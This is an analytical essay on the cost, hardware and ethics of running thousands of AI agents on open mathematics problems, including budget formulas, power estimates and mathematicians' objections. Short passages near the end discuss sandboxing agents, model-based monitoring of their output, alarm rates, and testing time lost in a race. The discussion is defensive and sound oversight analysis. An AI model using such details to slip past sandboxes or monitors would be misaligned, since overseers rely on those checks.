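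Some of the increase may come from trying more problems, since OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many it tried before May or August. Existing models may also have been able to solve problems that nobody had tried them on. TheZvi quotes a user called Sauers who says that agents running on released models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had already solved some of the October problems. If that is correct, those problems could be solved without a new model or a large budget.

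The low cost of the solved problems is also partly a result of how a sweep works. If a procedure stops after a few hours, a problem that needs 300 hours counts as a failure and is left out of the average cost of a success. The October average is therefore of almost no use for estimating the cost of solving the 3,600 or so problems without published results. Some might be solvable for $10,000 each, and others might remain unsolved after $10 million.

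People who favour large budgets can point to the most famous results. The Navier–Stokes proof used thousands of agents, the strip without zeros used a special procedure, and the Riemann proof used weeks of a specialist's time. But organisations spend more money and attention on famous problems, so heavy spending doesn't show that a problem needed it. OpenAI has not published a three-hour attempt at the same version of Navier–Stokes by a single agent using the same model. Such an attempt would probably have failed, given how long the larger effort took, but that is a guess.

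Better models seem to explain most of the progress across large collections of problems, while extra computation or expert help has probably mattered for some of the hardest ones. The evidence on how large a budget those problems needed is much weaker.

### A test at several budgets

The missing comparison is between runs of the same model on the same problems at several budgets. A developer could choose 100 open problems before the test begins and give the model up to $300 for each, then $3,000, then $30,000. The prompts, tools and human help would have to stay the same. The developer would start afresh at each budget so that the larger runs couldn't use work from the smaller ones. Lean would check the answers, and people would check the Lean statements before the test.

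The full set of runs would cost at most $3.33 million for one model. Repeating it with an older model would bring the total to about $6.7 million, roughly the public price of the Navier–Stokes run. The developer could then see how much more it has to spend on the older model to solve as many problems as the newer one. If the older model solves fewer problems at $30,000 each than the newer one solves at $300 each, model quality matters more than a hundredfold increase in budget, at least for those problems.

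The number of problems solved at each budget would also indicate whether and how extra spending helps. Suppose the model solves three of the 100 problems at $300. If the problems are equally hard and the extra money buys independent attempts, it should solve about 26 at $3,000. Solving only four or five would suggest that most of the rest need an idea the model is very unlikely to find. Solving well over 26 would suggest that longer reasoning or cooperation between agents works better than repeated independent attempts.

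The developer would need to keep all solutions private until the last run ended, because a published proof could enter another model's training data or search results. For the same reason, a test on Navier–Stokes would now need a model trained before September and a stored copy of the internet from that time. OpenAI used a stored copy in its original run, so it may be able to repeat the work with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents. It would need several runs at each size, since a single success could be luck.

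## The hardware and software such a run needs

OpenAI has disclosed how many agents worked on Navier–Stokes and how much they wrote, but not how many chips they ran on. Published measurements of other large models suggest a few thousand chips, which would use about 1% of the power capacity of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. That estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because the size of the internal model is unknown. Even so, a large AI company would probably find it harder to keep thousands of agents doing useful work for days than to find the chips.

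### From electricity to tokens

An accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic of AI models. NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 is a rack of 72 accelerators that exchange data quickly enough to run one very large model together. Speeds per chip and per megawatt published by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, imply that each GB300 uses about 2.1 kilowatts, which probably includes its share of the server and networking equipment. Cooling and other losses typically add 20 to 40% at peak, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

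Accelerators handle a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, they process many input tokens at once. In the second, called decode, they generate the output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For each new token, the accelerators must fetch the model's weights (the numbers set during training) from memory. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can read data from memory, therefore limits how fast they can generate output.

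SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* use GLM-5 as an example, an open model that uses about 21 gigabytes of weights for each token. A server with eight B200 accelerators can read 64,000 gigabytes a second, so in theory it could generate about 3,000 tokens a second for one user. But the fastest conventional systems in the tests reached only 256 tokens a second with inputs of about 1,000 tokens, and 181 with inputs of about 8,000, because the chips lose time starting and synchronising many small programs for every token.

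Operators can generate many more tokens with the same chips by batching, which means fetching the weights once and using them to compute the next token for many agents. Larger batches raise the total output, but each agent waits longer for its next token. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's throughput from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second.

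The Navier–Stokes agents averaged 41 tokens a second, close to the economical end of that range. That speed suits a search in which nobody is waiting for a reply, but it limits how much reasoning one agent can do in a given time. Specialised software called TileRT has reached 340 tokens a second running GLM-5 on 8,000-token inputs. At that speed, an agent could write 108 million tokens instead of 13 million in 88 hours. But TileRT serves only one request at a time on eight B200s, so 10,000 such agents would need 80,000 accelerators and roughly 150 megawatts.

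### Memory for thousands of long conversations

While a model works, it stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. This store is called the KV cache, short for "key–value". The agents in a batch can share the weights and the cache for any opening text they have in common, but each needs its own cache for the rest.

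An agent's cache grows because every step adds a tool's output to the text the model must process. SemiAnalysis built a benchmark called AgentX from recordings of real coding agents. Its median request has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, according to vLLM (2026), which develops a widely used program for running language models. More than 96% of the input repeats earlier text, so a system that keeps its caches avoids reprocessing nearly all of it.

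In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) measured how many tokens one server can keep cached. Running DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion weights, eight B300 accelerators held caches for about 43 million tokens while serving 384 agent sessions. Eight B200s have two-thirds as much memory but held only 22 million, because the weights, at half a byte each, take up 800 gigabytes on either server. That leaves about 640 gigabytes for caches on the B200s and 1,360 on the B300s. Each token therefore needs about 30 kilobytes, and a 142,000-token conversation about 4 gigabytes.

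vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1* (2026) describes two usual remedies for when the accelerator's memory runs out. The software can delete one agent's cache and recalculate it later, which delays that agent, or move the cache to the server's ordinary memory. Most models need the whole cache back on the accelerator before they can continue, so moving it mainly helps while an agent waits for a tool. Some newer models use only selected tokens, but LMSYS's *HiSparse* (2026) notes that their full cache normally still has to stay in fast memory.

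The software also has to send each agent's next request to the chips that hold its cache. In one AgentX test on GB200s, requests often went to the wrong chips, so the system reused only 28.8% of its input when it could have reused 96%. When a 300,000-token session went to the wrong chip, the system had to process its input again from the start.

### How many accelerators, and how much power

The simplest estimate of how many accelerators the run needs divides its average rate of 410,000 output tokens a second by the output of one accelerator. In a favourable case listed in NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub*, 72 GB300s running DeepSeek-R1 produce 260,098 tokens a second, or about 3,600 per chip. The test allows at most 15 milliseconds per token, so each user gets at least 67 tokens a second, more than OpenAI's agents averaged. But DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025,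 and the test uses separate questions rather than conversations that grow for days.

Long inputs sharply slow token generation. The technology site Wccftech reports a peak of 226 tokens a second per GB300 in a long-context test of a DeepSeek model. Model design affects speed as much. Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its weights for every token, produced 259 tokens a second per GB300 in benchmark results that NVIDIA retrieved in April 2026. DeepSeek-R1, which uses a small part of its weights for each token, produced 8,064 in the same type of test.

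The table uses the favourable and long-context rates, and repeats each with a tenth of the throughput. The right-hand columns assume that the agents wrote nearly all the tokens during the last 38 hours, at 950,000 a second.

| Output tokens per second per chip | Chips at 410,000 a second | Power | Chips at 950,000 a second | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,600 (short questions) | 110 | 0.2 MW | 260 | 0.6 MW |
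| 360 (a tenth of that) | 1,100 | 2.4 MW | 2,600 | 5.5 MW |
| 226 (long context) | 1,800 | 3.8 MW | 4,200 | 8.8 MW |
| 23 (a tenth of that) | 18,000 | 38 MW | 42,000 | 88 MW |

These figures assume that every chip is a GB300 using 2.1 kilowatts, that the chips stay busy, and that the 226 includes only output tokens. The rows with a tenth of the throughput allow for a much larger model, many input tokens or idle chips.

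The hardware can also be estimated by counting agents rather than tokens. In vLLM's tests, 12 GB300s served 256 agent sessions with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 16 served 48 sessions with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Both setups gave nearly all users around 60 tokens a second. At those ratios, 10,000 agents would need about 470 chips and 1 megawatt with the DeepSeek model, or 3,300 chips and 7 megawatts with Kimi K3. Quilici and colleagues consider Kimi K3 similar in size to Anthropic's largest models, which makes it the better stand-in for OpenAI's. However, coding agents often wait for tools, so agents that write almost continuously would need more chips.

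Throughput figures for agents can be very misleading here. vLLM reports 83,000 tokens a second per chip for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but that includes every input token reused from cache, while the run's 410,000 tokens a second includes only new output. Dividing one by the other would wrongly suggest that five chips were enough for the whole run.

The "millions of dollars" Axios reported suggests a larger run. By vLLM's figures, owning and operating a GB300 costs $2.31 an hour, so 3,300 of them would cost about $680,000 for 88 hours. Between $2 million and $6.5 million would cover 10,000 to 32,000 chips, drawing 21 to 67 megawatts, for the same time. OpenAI's model may need several times as much hardware as Kimi K3, or the executives may have quoted a figure closer to a selling price. The second explanation seems more likely, since 32,000 chips would mean three accelerators for each agent.

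One large site could supply any of these amounts of power. As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site at about 1,037 megawatts, xAI's Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Abilene site at 824. The Kimi K3 estimate is less than 1% of Abilene's capacity, and the highest figure in the table is 11% of it.

### Dividing the work and merging the results

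OpenAI has explained how it assigned work to groups of agents, but not how the agents divided the work within a group. A common method is to keep a shared list of unfinished tasks, such as lemmas to prove. An agent claims a task, works on it and records the result. If the agent stops responding, the software returns the task to the list.

Communication has to be selective at this scale. The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages in 88 hours, or about nine a second. If each message were 100 tokens long and went to all 10,000 agents, every agent would have to read 270 million tokens, about 20 times as much as it wrote. Agents therefore need small groups or searchable shared notes.

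Merging results has a similar limit. If 10,000 agents each wrote a 500-token summary, the summaries would total 5 million tokens, too many for a model that can consider a million at once. Software can instead merge them in layers, first within each group and then between groups. OpenAI used Codex for the second step. A summary can easily leave out an unusual but important idea, so it helps to keep the original notes where agents can find them.

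### Keeping agents going for days

The long runs described earlier used about 60 to 10,000 agents and lasted one and a half to four days. Ordinary use is much smaller. Tunguz, an investor who relays OpenAI's figures, writes that a typical OpenAI researcher ran four agents in parallel in mid-August 2026. Together, the research staff logged 3.14 agent-workdays for every eight-hour human shift. These figures measure how long agents ran, but not how much of that time was productive. OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes run doesn't include how many agents stalled, repeated old work or had to start again.

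An agent that writes 13 million tokens can't fit them all in its context. AgentX allows contexts of up to a million tokens, and if OpenAI's model has a similar limit, each agent had to drop or condense its history at least a dozen times. The usual technique is compaction, in which the model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The agent can also save notes and programs as files and reopen them later.

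Compaction can make a guess look like a fact, because it removes the doubts and failed checks behind the guess from the record. Lemmas that Lean has accepted are much safer to carry forward. The earlier experiments on planted errors and on erasing agents' records suggest that a short, reliable record is better than a long one.

Software faults can also look like failures of reasoning. Quilici and colleagues describe a test that placed 128 facts in a shared text of 127,500 tokens. The model retrieved only two of them because the software was putting parts of the cache in the wrong positions. After engineers fixed this, the model retrieved all 128. A speed test would have missed the fault because the system was fast even when its answers were wrong.

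Restarting an agent is fairly easy if the software saves the agent's text and files after every step. If a server fails, another can read the saved text and rebuild the cache. If one agent in 1,000 failed each hour, a run with 10,000 agents would have 880 failures in 88 hours, too many for people to handle individually. Changing the model, as OpenAI did during its run, makes every cache useless because the caches depend on the model's weights. With 10,000 agents at 142,000 tokens each, the new model would have to read 1.4 billion tokens before all the agents could continue.

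One agent's long input can delay many short ones from other agents, because vLLM normally processes new text in order of arrival. Limiting how much of a long input it processes at each step raised total throughput by up to 93% in one configuration and made output for individual users about 2.3 times as fast, although the agent with the long input waited longer.

### Tools, proof checks and supervision

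Agents' programs and proof checks mostly run on ordinary processors. If each of 10,000 agents submits a Lean check every ten minutes, and each check occupies one processor core for a minute, the run would need about 1,000 cores for checking alone. These would cost little compared with thousands of accelerators. With too few cores, checks would queue, and the waiting agents' caches would still take up memory. The system should also detect when agents submit the same lemma and check it only once.

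Each program should run in a sandbox, an environment that limits the files and networks it can reach. Otherwise one faulty program could damage other agents' work, and an agent could look for a published answer or affect outside systems. OpenAI says it applied the same monitoring and isolation as in its evaluations of frontier models. A stored copy of the internet also makes it easier to check afterwards what the agents could have seen.

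People can't monitor such a run by reading all its output. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 740 years without a break to read 130 billion tokens. In practice, other models have to read the output and pass suspicious cases to people. If one agent-hour in 10,000 raised an alarm, 10,000 agents would produce 88 alarms in 88 hours, which a small team could investigate, but a rate of one in 100 would produce 8,800.

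### Who has the scarce parts

Quilici and colleagues consider power a harder constraint than money for the leading AI companies. New sites also take years to build and require enormous capital. Epoch AI estimates that computing equipment and the buildings for it cost $38 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the 7 megawatts of equipment in the Kimi K3 estimate would cost about $270 million to build, hundreds of times the cost of using it for 88 hours, so only an organisation that already has the machines or can rent them would consider such a run.

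The number of chips an organisation has is a poor guide to what it can do, because memory and software matter so much. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, a GB300 running Kimi K3 processes 11,814 tokens a second at one operating point, including cached input, while the older H200 processes 70. Part of this gap exists because developers have done little to adapt the software to older chips. Still, a university with several hundred H200s would have far less capacity for the largest models than the chip count alone would indicate.

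Universities could still afford a smaller run. At vLLM's cost for Kimi K3, running 100 agents for 50 hours, as in OpenAI's Euler effort, would come to about $3,900. Renting the machines would cost more, but a research grant could probably cover it. Universities would not, however, have OpenAI's internal model. If that model was the main reason for the Euler result, lack of access to it limits them more than lack of chips.

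Governments have large computers but may depend on companies for the best models. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission aims to combine supercomputers, experiments and manufacturing in one AI platform for science. Nicholson (2025) reports in *OpenAI Forum Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Breakthroughs* that OpenAI has put a frontier model on Venado, a classified government supercomputer. Brian Spears, a Livermore physicist who helps direct the Genesis Mission, described agents that can set up simulations, plan thousands of runs and analyse the results. People remain responsible for checking the results. A government can therefore run a company's model on its own machines, but these agents mostly direct conventional simulations, which is different from having thousands of agents search for one proof.

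### Using a whole site on one problem

At 2.1 kilowatts per chip, Abilene's 824 megawatts would power about 390,000 GB300s. With three agents per chip, as in the Kimi K3 test, those chips would run nearly 1.2 million agents, almost 120 times as many as in OpenAI's successful group.

The network would probably not be the main obstacle. Training a model requires its chips to exchange huge amounts of data constantly, but agents mostly exchange text. The chips running each copy of the model need to be closely connected, but different copies could run in different buildings or countries. An organisation could therefore assemble a very large run from spare capacity at several sites.

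Getting permission to use all of that capacity is harder. Epoch AI notes that a site can run many workloads and serve several users, and that the contracts are often secret. Different companies may own the building, own the chips and use them. Even a company that controls every chip would have to interrupt its customers' work or its own training to free them all at once.

A million agents would also need enough different things to do. Otherwise, more hardware would only produce more of the same attempts, as in the university competition described earlier. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects eventually to have "a whole research lab in a data center", with people still setting the goals. A laboratory of that size could more easily keep its agents busy on many questions than on one, unless that question divides into thousands of parts that agents can solve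 and check separately.

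## When an organisation should spend, wait or refrain

An organisation with enough chips and a capable model still has to decide whether to use them on a given problem. It can start at once, wait until computation gets cheaper, or leave the problem alone. Simple arithmetic helps a lot in choosing between the first two, even though several of the numbers have to be guessed. The reasons for leaving a problem alone mostly concern costs to other people, which organisations usually omit from their accounts.

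### What a solution has to be worth

Call the value of a solution to the organisation V, and the amount by which a run raises the chance of having one Δp. The run is worthwhile if

V × Δp > K

where K is the value of everything the organisation gives up to carry it out. An organisation that rents its chips gives up mainly the rent. One that owns them gives up electricity, staff time and whatever the chips would have earned in their best other use. It should not add a market rent to those lost earnings, because that would count the same chips twice.

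If the run's cost, K, is $10 million, a solution must be worth more than $20 million to justify the run if it raises the chance of having one by 50 percentage points, and more than $1 billion if it raises the chance by only one point.

If someone else may solve the problem anyway, a run adds less to the chance of having a solution than its own chance of success. Suppose a $10 million run has a 40% chance of success, and there is an independent 30% chance that other people will publish a solution in time. The run raises the chance of having a solution from 30% to 58%, a gain of 28 percentage points. To justify the run, an organisation that only wants the answer would have to value it at about $36 million, rather than the $25 million implied by the 40% chance alone.

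The organisation doesn't have to commit the whole budget at the start, either. Take the earlier example of a model that either succeeds twice in 10,000 attempts or can't solve the problem at all, and suppose the two cases are equally likely. Each attempt costs $100 and a solution is worth $5 million. Another attempt is worth $100 only while the chance that the model can solve the problem is above 10%. Each failure lowers that chance, and it reaches 10% after about 11,000 failures. The organisation should therefore stop if it has spent about $1.1 million without finding a solution.

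### Results that earn nothing directly

The $1 million prize for Navier–Stokes would not have covered the cost of OpenAI's effort, which comes to about $15 million at public prices, including work on the other problems.

OpenAI gives a different reason for the work, which is that it wanted to inform the world about the pace of AI progress and what to expect from coming models. It describes the whole effort as an evaluation of its new model. An evaluation is useful even if every problem stays unsolved, so part of the money was spent on testing the model.

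Publicity is the other obvious gain. Gizmodo quotes an X user who thought OpenAI "needed a headline" before someone else got the credit. The user was guessing at OpenAI's motives, but publicity could plausibly repay the spending. If a famous result raised a company's annual sales of $20 billion by 0.15%, and the company kept half of the extra revenue, it would recover $15 million.

Computing has a long history of such displays. *Simulations* (2012), a text on scientific computing, describes the contest to run the largest or longest simulation. It concludes that these records may help advertise a new computer but soon fall and usually have limited scientific impact. A proof lasts longer than a record because nobody can beat it with a larger computation. But its advertising value may not last much longer than a record's, since within eleven weeks of OpenAI's announcement the headlines were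 about the Riemann hypothesis instead.

A company that benefits from publicity also has a reason to exaggerate. The Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians about AI, warns of "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate what products can do, The Next Web reports. One of OpenAI's results concerned the soficity problem, the question of whether finite arrangements can approximate every infinite group. The mathematician Fournier-Facio objected in Scientific American that the press release left out two recent papers showing that human mathematicians were not stuck, though he thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in their paper. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians.

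These gains count in V for the company but are worth much less to everyone else. Announcing a theorem a week before a competitor could bring a company millions of dollars in business, but the rest of the world would only get the theorem a week sooner.

### Other uses of the same chips

Of the other uses for the chips, serving customers is the easiest to price. If customers would have bought the 130 billion output tokens used on Navier–Stokes, OpenAI gave up about $6.5 million in sales. If the chips would otherwise have been idle, it lost little more than the cost of electricity. A company short of chips may lose more than the sales, because customers it turns away can move to a competitor.

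Automated staff work can cost more to give up. Suppose a company's engineers get $2 of useful work from every $1 of computation, and the company has no spare chips. A run that uses $10 million of computation then costs the company $20 million of work. If the run adds ten percentage points to the chance of a solution, the solution must be worth at least $200 million, rather than $100 million, to justify the run.

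Training also competes for chips, and its benefits reach every later use of the model. In an interview from about March 2026 (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*), Jakub Pachocki said that OpenAI explicitly reserves "a large chunk of compute" for the methods it expects to scale best, though he gave no percentages. He admitted that this isn't always the most efficient allocation, since the same chips could slightly speed up many smaller projects. But he worried that a company that divides its efforts among too many projects never does the things that matter most.

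Pachocki also said that OpenAI asks whether its researchers understand a method, whether it will scale, and whether they can build on it or it is a one-off. A single theorem does badly on the last question, while a system for coordinating 10,000 agents does better because OpenAI can use it again. He said that mathematics had been the company's "North Star" because progress in it is easy to measure, but that the focus was moving to models that are useful in the real world. Six months later the company was spending millions of dollars on Millennium problems. That fits his account if the purpose was to test a general method, but less well if it was to prove a theorem.

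### When waiting brings the answer sooner

Computers get faster, so a long calculation can finish earlier if it starts later. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) analyses this effect. It assumes that a researcher has a fixed budget, buys one computer and uses it until the job is done.

Suppose the job would take N years on the computer that the budget buys today, and that the speed the budget buys grows continuously at a rate g per year. After a wait of s years, the new computer is e^(gs) times as fast. The job finishes after

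T(s) = s + N·e^(−gs)

years, where the first term is the wait and the second is the computing time. The rate at which the finishing time changes with the wait is

dT/ds = 1 − gN·e^(−gs)

At s = 0 this equals 1 − gN. A short wait therefore brings completion forward only if gN exceeds 1, that is, if the job would take more than 1/g years if started now. In that case the best wait is ln(gN)/g years, and the computing then takes 1/g years.

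If the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, as in the version of Moore's law they used, 1/g is about 26 months. A job that would take 41.2 months on a computer bought today finishes about three months sooner if the researcher waits a year, buys a faster computer and runs it for 26 months. Any job shorter than 26 months should start immediately. *Simulations* repeats the calculation and adds that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will eventually fail.

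If the speed a fixed budget buys for AI grows by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, the threshold 1/g is between five and seven and a half months. OpenAI's run lasted 88 hours, so waiting could have produced its answer sooner only if speeds doubled at least every 61 hours.

The argument for waiting is even weaker for rented computation, because the user can switch machines. OpenAI switched to a better model partway through its run. If users can do this and keep the work already done, starting earlier never makes them finish later, though it may cost more.

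An important exception is a problem that today's model has no chance of solving, however long it runs. Only a better model will help, so an early start produces nothing except a record of failures.

### When waiting saves money

Most concentrated runs are short enough that delay only postpones the answer. It may still make the answer much cheaper. If a run costs C today and the price falls by a factor of k each year, one day's delay saves

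C × (1 − k^(−1/365)), or roughly C × ln(k)/365

For a run that costs $10 million today, the savings are as follows.

| Yearly fall in price | Saved by waiting a day | Saved by waiting 30 days | Saved by waiting a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $19,000 | $0.6 million | $5 million |
| 5 times | $44,000 | $1.2 million | $8 million |
| 10 times | $63,000 | $1.7 million | $9 million |

If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year and the run is certain to succeed, spending now makes sense only if having the answer a day earlier is worth more than about $44,000 to $63,000. The threshold rises when success is uncertain, because waiting saves money whether or not the run works, while spending now brings an earlier answer only if it does. With a 20% chance of success, the answer must be worth about $220,000 to $315,000 for each day gained.

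The case for waiting weakens as the price falls, because there is less left to save. Suppose a run costs $10 million today, success is certain and an earlier answer is worth $20,000 a day. If prices fall fivefold a year, the organisation should wait about 179 days, by which time the run costs $4.5 million. If they fall tenfold, it should wait about 182 days and pay $3.2 million. The waits are nearly equal because a faster fall saves more per day at first but sooner leaves little to save.

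For pure mathematics, even $20,000 may overstate the value of having an answer a day sooner. The Navier–Stokes answer had no immediate practical use, so each day that the question stayed open in August probably did not cost anyone $44,000. OpenAI should probably have waited unless it had other reasons to hurry, such as testing its model or getting the answer first.

### Why estimates of falling prices disagree

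This calculation depends heavily on how fast prices fall each year, and different ways of measuring the fall give very different results. The simplest is to follow the price of a token from a company's leading model. OpenAI's price per million output tokens fell from $60 for o1-preview in 2024 to $50 for GPT-6 Astra, or about 9% a year. At that rate, delaying a $10 million run by a day would save only about $2,500.

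But a token from Astra can do far more than a token from o1-preview. Another approach is to record the lowest price at which any model reaches a fixed standard, such as a certain score on a mathematics test. Measured this way, prices usually fall much faster, since a small new model can often match a large old one. Noam Brown's conjecture that a $1 million capability might cost $100 a year later is an extreme case. If he were right, a day's delay would save about $249,000, a hundred times the saving calculated from token prices.

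Even studies that fix a standard can disagree. Many cheap models soon meet an easy standard, while only one expensive model may meet a hard one. Some researchers use list prices, which can fall because competition cuts profits, and others try to isolate improvements in chips or software. The number of tokens also matters, since a model that costs half as much per token but writes four times as many costs twice as much to use.

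An organisation needs to know the cost of a given chance of solving one particular open problem, which none of these measures gives directly. That cost has no price history until a model solves the problem, and it may fall in jumps. In the earlier example of repeated attempts, a better model cut the cost of the same chance of success from $100 million to $1 million, with no change in the price of a token. Shortages of chips or power could counteract such falls by keeping rents high. A fall of 5 to 10 times a year is therefore a reasonable figure to try in the formula, but anyone planning a run should also check whether the decision would change if the fall were only twofold.

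### When a rival is close

A rival's progress can make waiting much more expensive for an organisation that wants to be first. Suppose being first is worth $100 million and the organisation's own run has an even chance of success. Each day of delay then has an expected cost of $50 million multiplied by the chance that the rival publishes that day. That exceeds the $44,000 to $63,000 a day saved by waiting once the rival has about a 3 or 4% chance of publishing within the next month.

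An organisation that only wants the answer should do the opposite and become more willing to wait as a rival gets closer. If the rival has a 1% chance each day of publishing a solution, each day's wait gives the organisation a 1% chance of saving its $10 million. That adds an average of $100,000 to the value of waiting another day.

Judging by its own account, OpenAI belongs with the first kind of organisation. OpenAI says that when it finished the proof, it still thought others had already solved Navier–Stokes. If so, it was not spending the money mainly to find out the answer, but it could still learn what its model could do and share the credit.

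Races of this kind can waste money, since two companies may each spend $10 million for credit that only one of them gets. They also burden people who never chose to race. Tristan Buckmaster told NPR that OpenAI's decision to rush out its answer had forced him to publish preliminary results.

### The Fields medallists' objection

The most prominent argument for restraint is *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, an open letter that Fields medallists published on September 11. Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* and NPR both report 25 signatories. El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica*, which covers an announcement OpenAI made ten days after the letter, gives 27. Two more may have signed in the meantime, but the letter had 25 signatories when it was published.

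The letter argues that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Mathematicians set problems partly so that students can develop their skills, a process that takes time and collaboration. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that the signatories range from Pierre Deligne, a 1978 medallist, to Yu Deng, a 2026 medallist. Some signatories had recently been hopeful about AI. Terence Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier, and in July Deng had described himself as "on the more optimistic side" in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.

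Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who did not sign the letter, gives a good example of what its signatories want to protect. As a boy of about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no two positive whole-number cubes add up to a third, and the same for every higher power. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those, and so on. For 1, 8, 27 and 64, the first differences are 7, 19 and 37, the next are 12 and 18, and the last is 6. He noticed that for *n*th powers the differences always end at n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. He never proved the theorem, but he understood the subject better when he met it later in class.

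In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but disagrees with the letter about what mathematics is for. Some mathematicians solve problems to gain understanding, while others seek understanding to solve problems, and he doesn't want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong. He has contacts at OpenAI and gets early access to some of its models, but says the company has never paid him.

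His reply weakens the claim that solving problems is only a means to something else, but it doesn't remove the harm to students. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University told Understanding AI that younger mathematicians are generally more anxious. According to the same article, AI may soon solve the manageable problems that supervisors give to graduate students. Many of the 20 or so mathematicians interviewed for the article were optimistic about their own work, but they were interviewed in July, before the Navier–Stokes run, so their answers are weak evidence of opinion since then.

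The letter's warning about "mass production" applies more directly to sweeps than to concentrated runs. A sweep can remove hundreds of research topics, including many that suit a doctoral student. A concentrated run removes only one, but it is likely to be a problem that draws people into the subject, as Fermat's Last Theorem drew Gowers. An organisation that takes the objection seriously would subtract the loss of these problems from V. Nobody has a good way to measure that loss, but for a theorem with no practical use it could easily exceed the value of having the answer a few months early.

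### Advice without a veto

On September 21 OpenAI announced that it would work with the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, or AGMAI. Its nine members include Gowers, Edward Witten and Martin Hairer, who had also signed the letter. OpenAI first approached some of them about an external board, but they formed an independent group instead. The members take no payment and have no power over any company's decisions. NPR reports that OpenAI said from the start that the group would not advise it on how to pace its internal progress in mathematics.

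AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (September 29, 2026) opens by asking companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that other scientists can't use. AGMAI had received more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. The paper appeals to the norm that authors should understand their own arguments, check them and take responsibility for them, which a company can't do if nobody there understands what the model wrote.

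A developer has good reason to find out what a model can do before releasing it, but it doesn't need open problems to do so. First Proof, for example, used problems that their authors had already solved. A similar test with more and harder problems would measure much of the same ability without taking any problem away from the people working on it. It could not show that a model can do what no person has done, which may be what a company wants to demonstrate.

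Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, insists that the group is independent and that its members have signed nothing that limits what they can say publicly, apart from the usual duty of confidentiality. El Comercio quotes him as writing that it would be very naive to think companies won't try to bend whatever the group says to suit their public relations.

OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week after the recommendations. The group's first task was to advise on how to release results that already existed, so the timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI ignored the recommendations. The request to stop producing such results was separate, and OpenAI had never agreed to take advice on that.

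### The call to stop working with OpenAI

After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics went further, urging mathematicians to end their work with OpenAI and calling the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power". A number of leading mathematicians had launched the association in the week of the Navier–Stokes announcement, though according to Howlett they had begun to organise it before that news. TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?* attributes the call to Tao, but the words it quotes come from a post by the association that he shared. OpenAI replied that it wants its progress to push the frontier of human knowledge and enable further work in mathematics.

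A boycott by experts could raise the cost of a run, because companies need them to choose problems, guide the agents, compare formal statements with the originals and explain the results. It would probably do less to stop runs altogether, because OpenAI employs its own mathematicians and the October sweep needed little outside help.

The main argument against a boycott is that it would remove some of the people best placed to insist on proper credit and readable proofs. Gowers also fears that mathematicians will become bitterly divided. An argument for a boycott is that a company can cite the involvement of outside mathematicians as a sign of approval, as the association says OpenAI has done with AGMAI. Which effect is larger depends on whether the company acts on the mathematicians' advice.

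### Pausing for safety

A company may also have to delay a run because it doesn't yet trust the model. Pachocki said in the March interview that AI companies must be prepared to make trade-offs, and possibly slow development, depending on what they observe. OpenAI acknowledged in its Navier–Stokes announcement that building controllable AI "may require more deliberate choices about the pace of progress".

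The run shows how a race can leave less time for caution. OpenAI had been training the model for only four days when it heard the rumour, and within the same week about 10,000 copies were at work. OpenAI says it kept its usual monitoring and isolation, but the further-trained version it adopted mid-run can't have had weeks of testing.

A concentrated run in pure mathematics is one of the cheapest things for a company to postpone. By the earlier calculation, a 30-day pause would save $1.2 million to $1.7 million on a $10 million run if prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Pausing a service that customers pay for, by contrast, costs money every day. A pause on training alone would still let a company run its existing models, but a pause on agents with tools would stop a concentrated run completely.

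If one company pauses alone, a competitor can get the result first. This common objection to pausing matters to the company but much less to anyone else, since the competitor still proves the theorem. If several companies paused together, none would fall behind the others. A better objection is that large runs reveal abilities the developer ought to know about. This is a reason to test a new model early, though a test with a hundred isolated agents may reveal most of what matters. OpenAI's Euler result came from a group of about that size.

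### Findings that have to stay secret

Some answers would be dangerous to publish. Much of the world's encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and a fast method could expose private messages and payments. Using such a method may take little more than running a program, whereas with most dangerous technologies, someone who learns the principle still has to build something.

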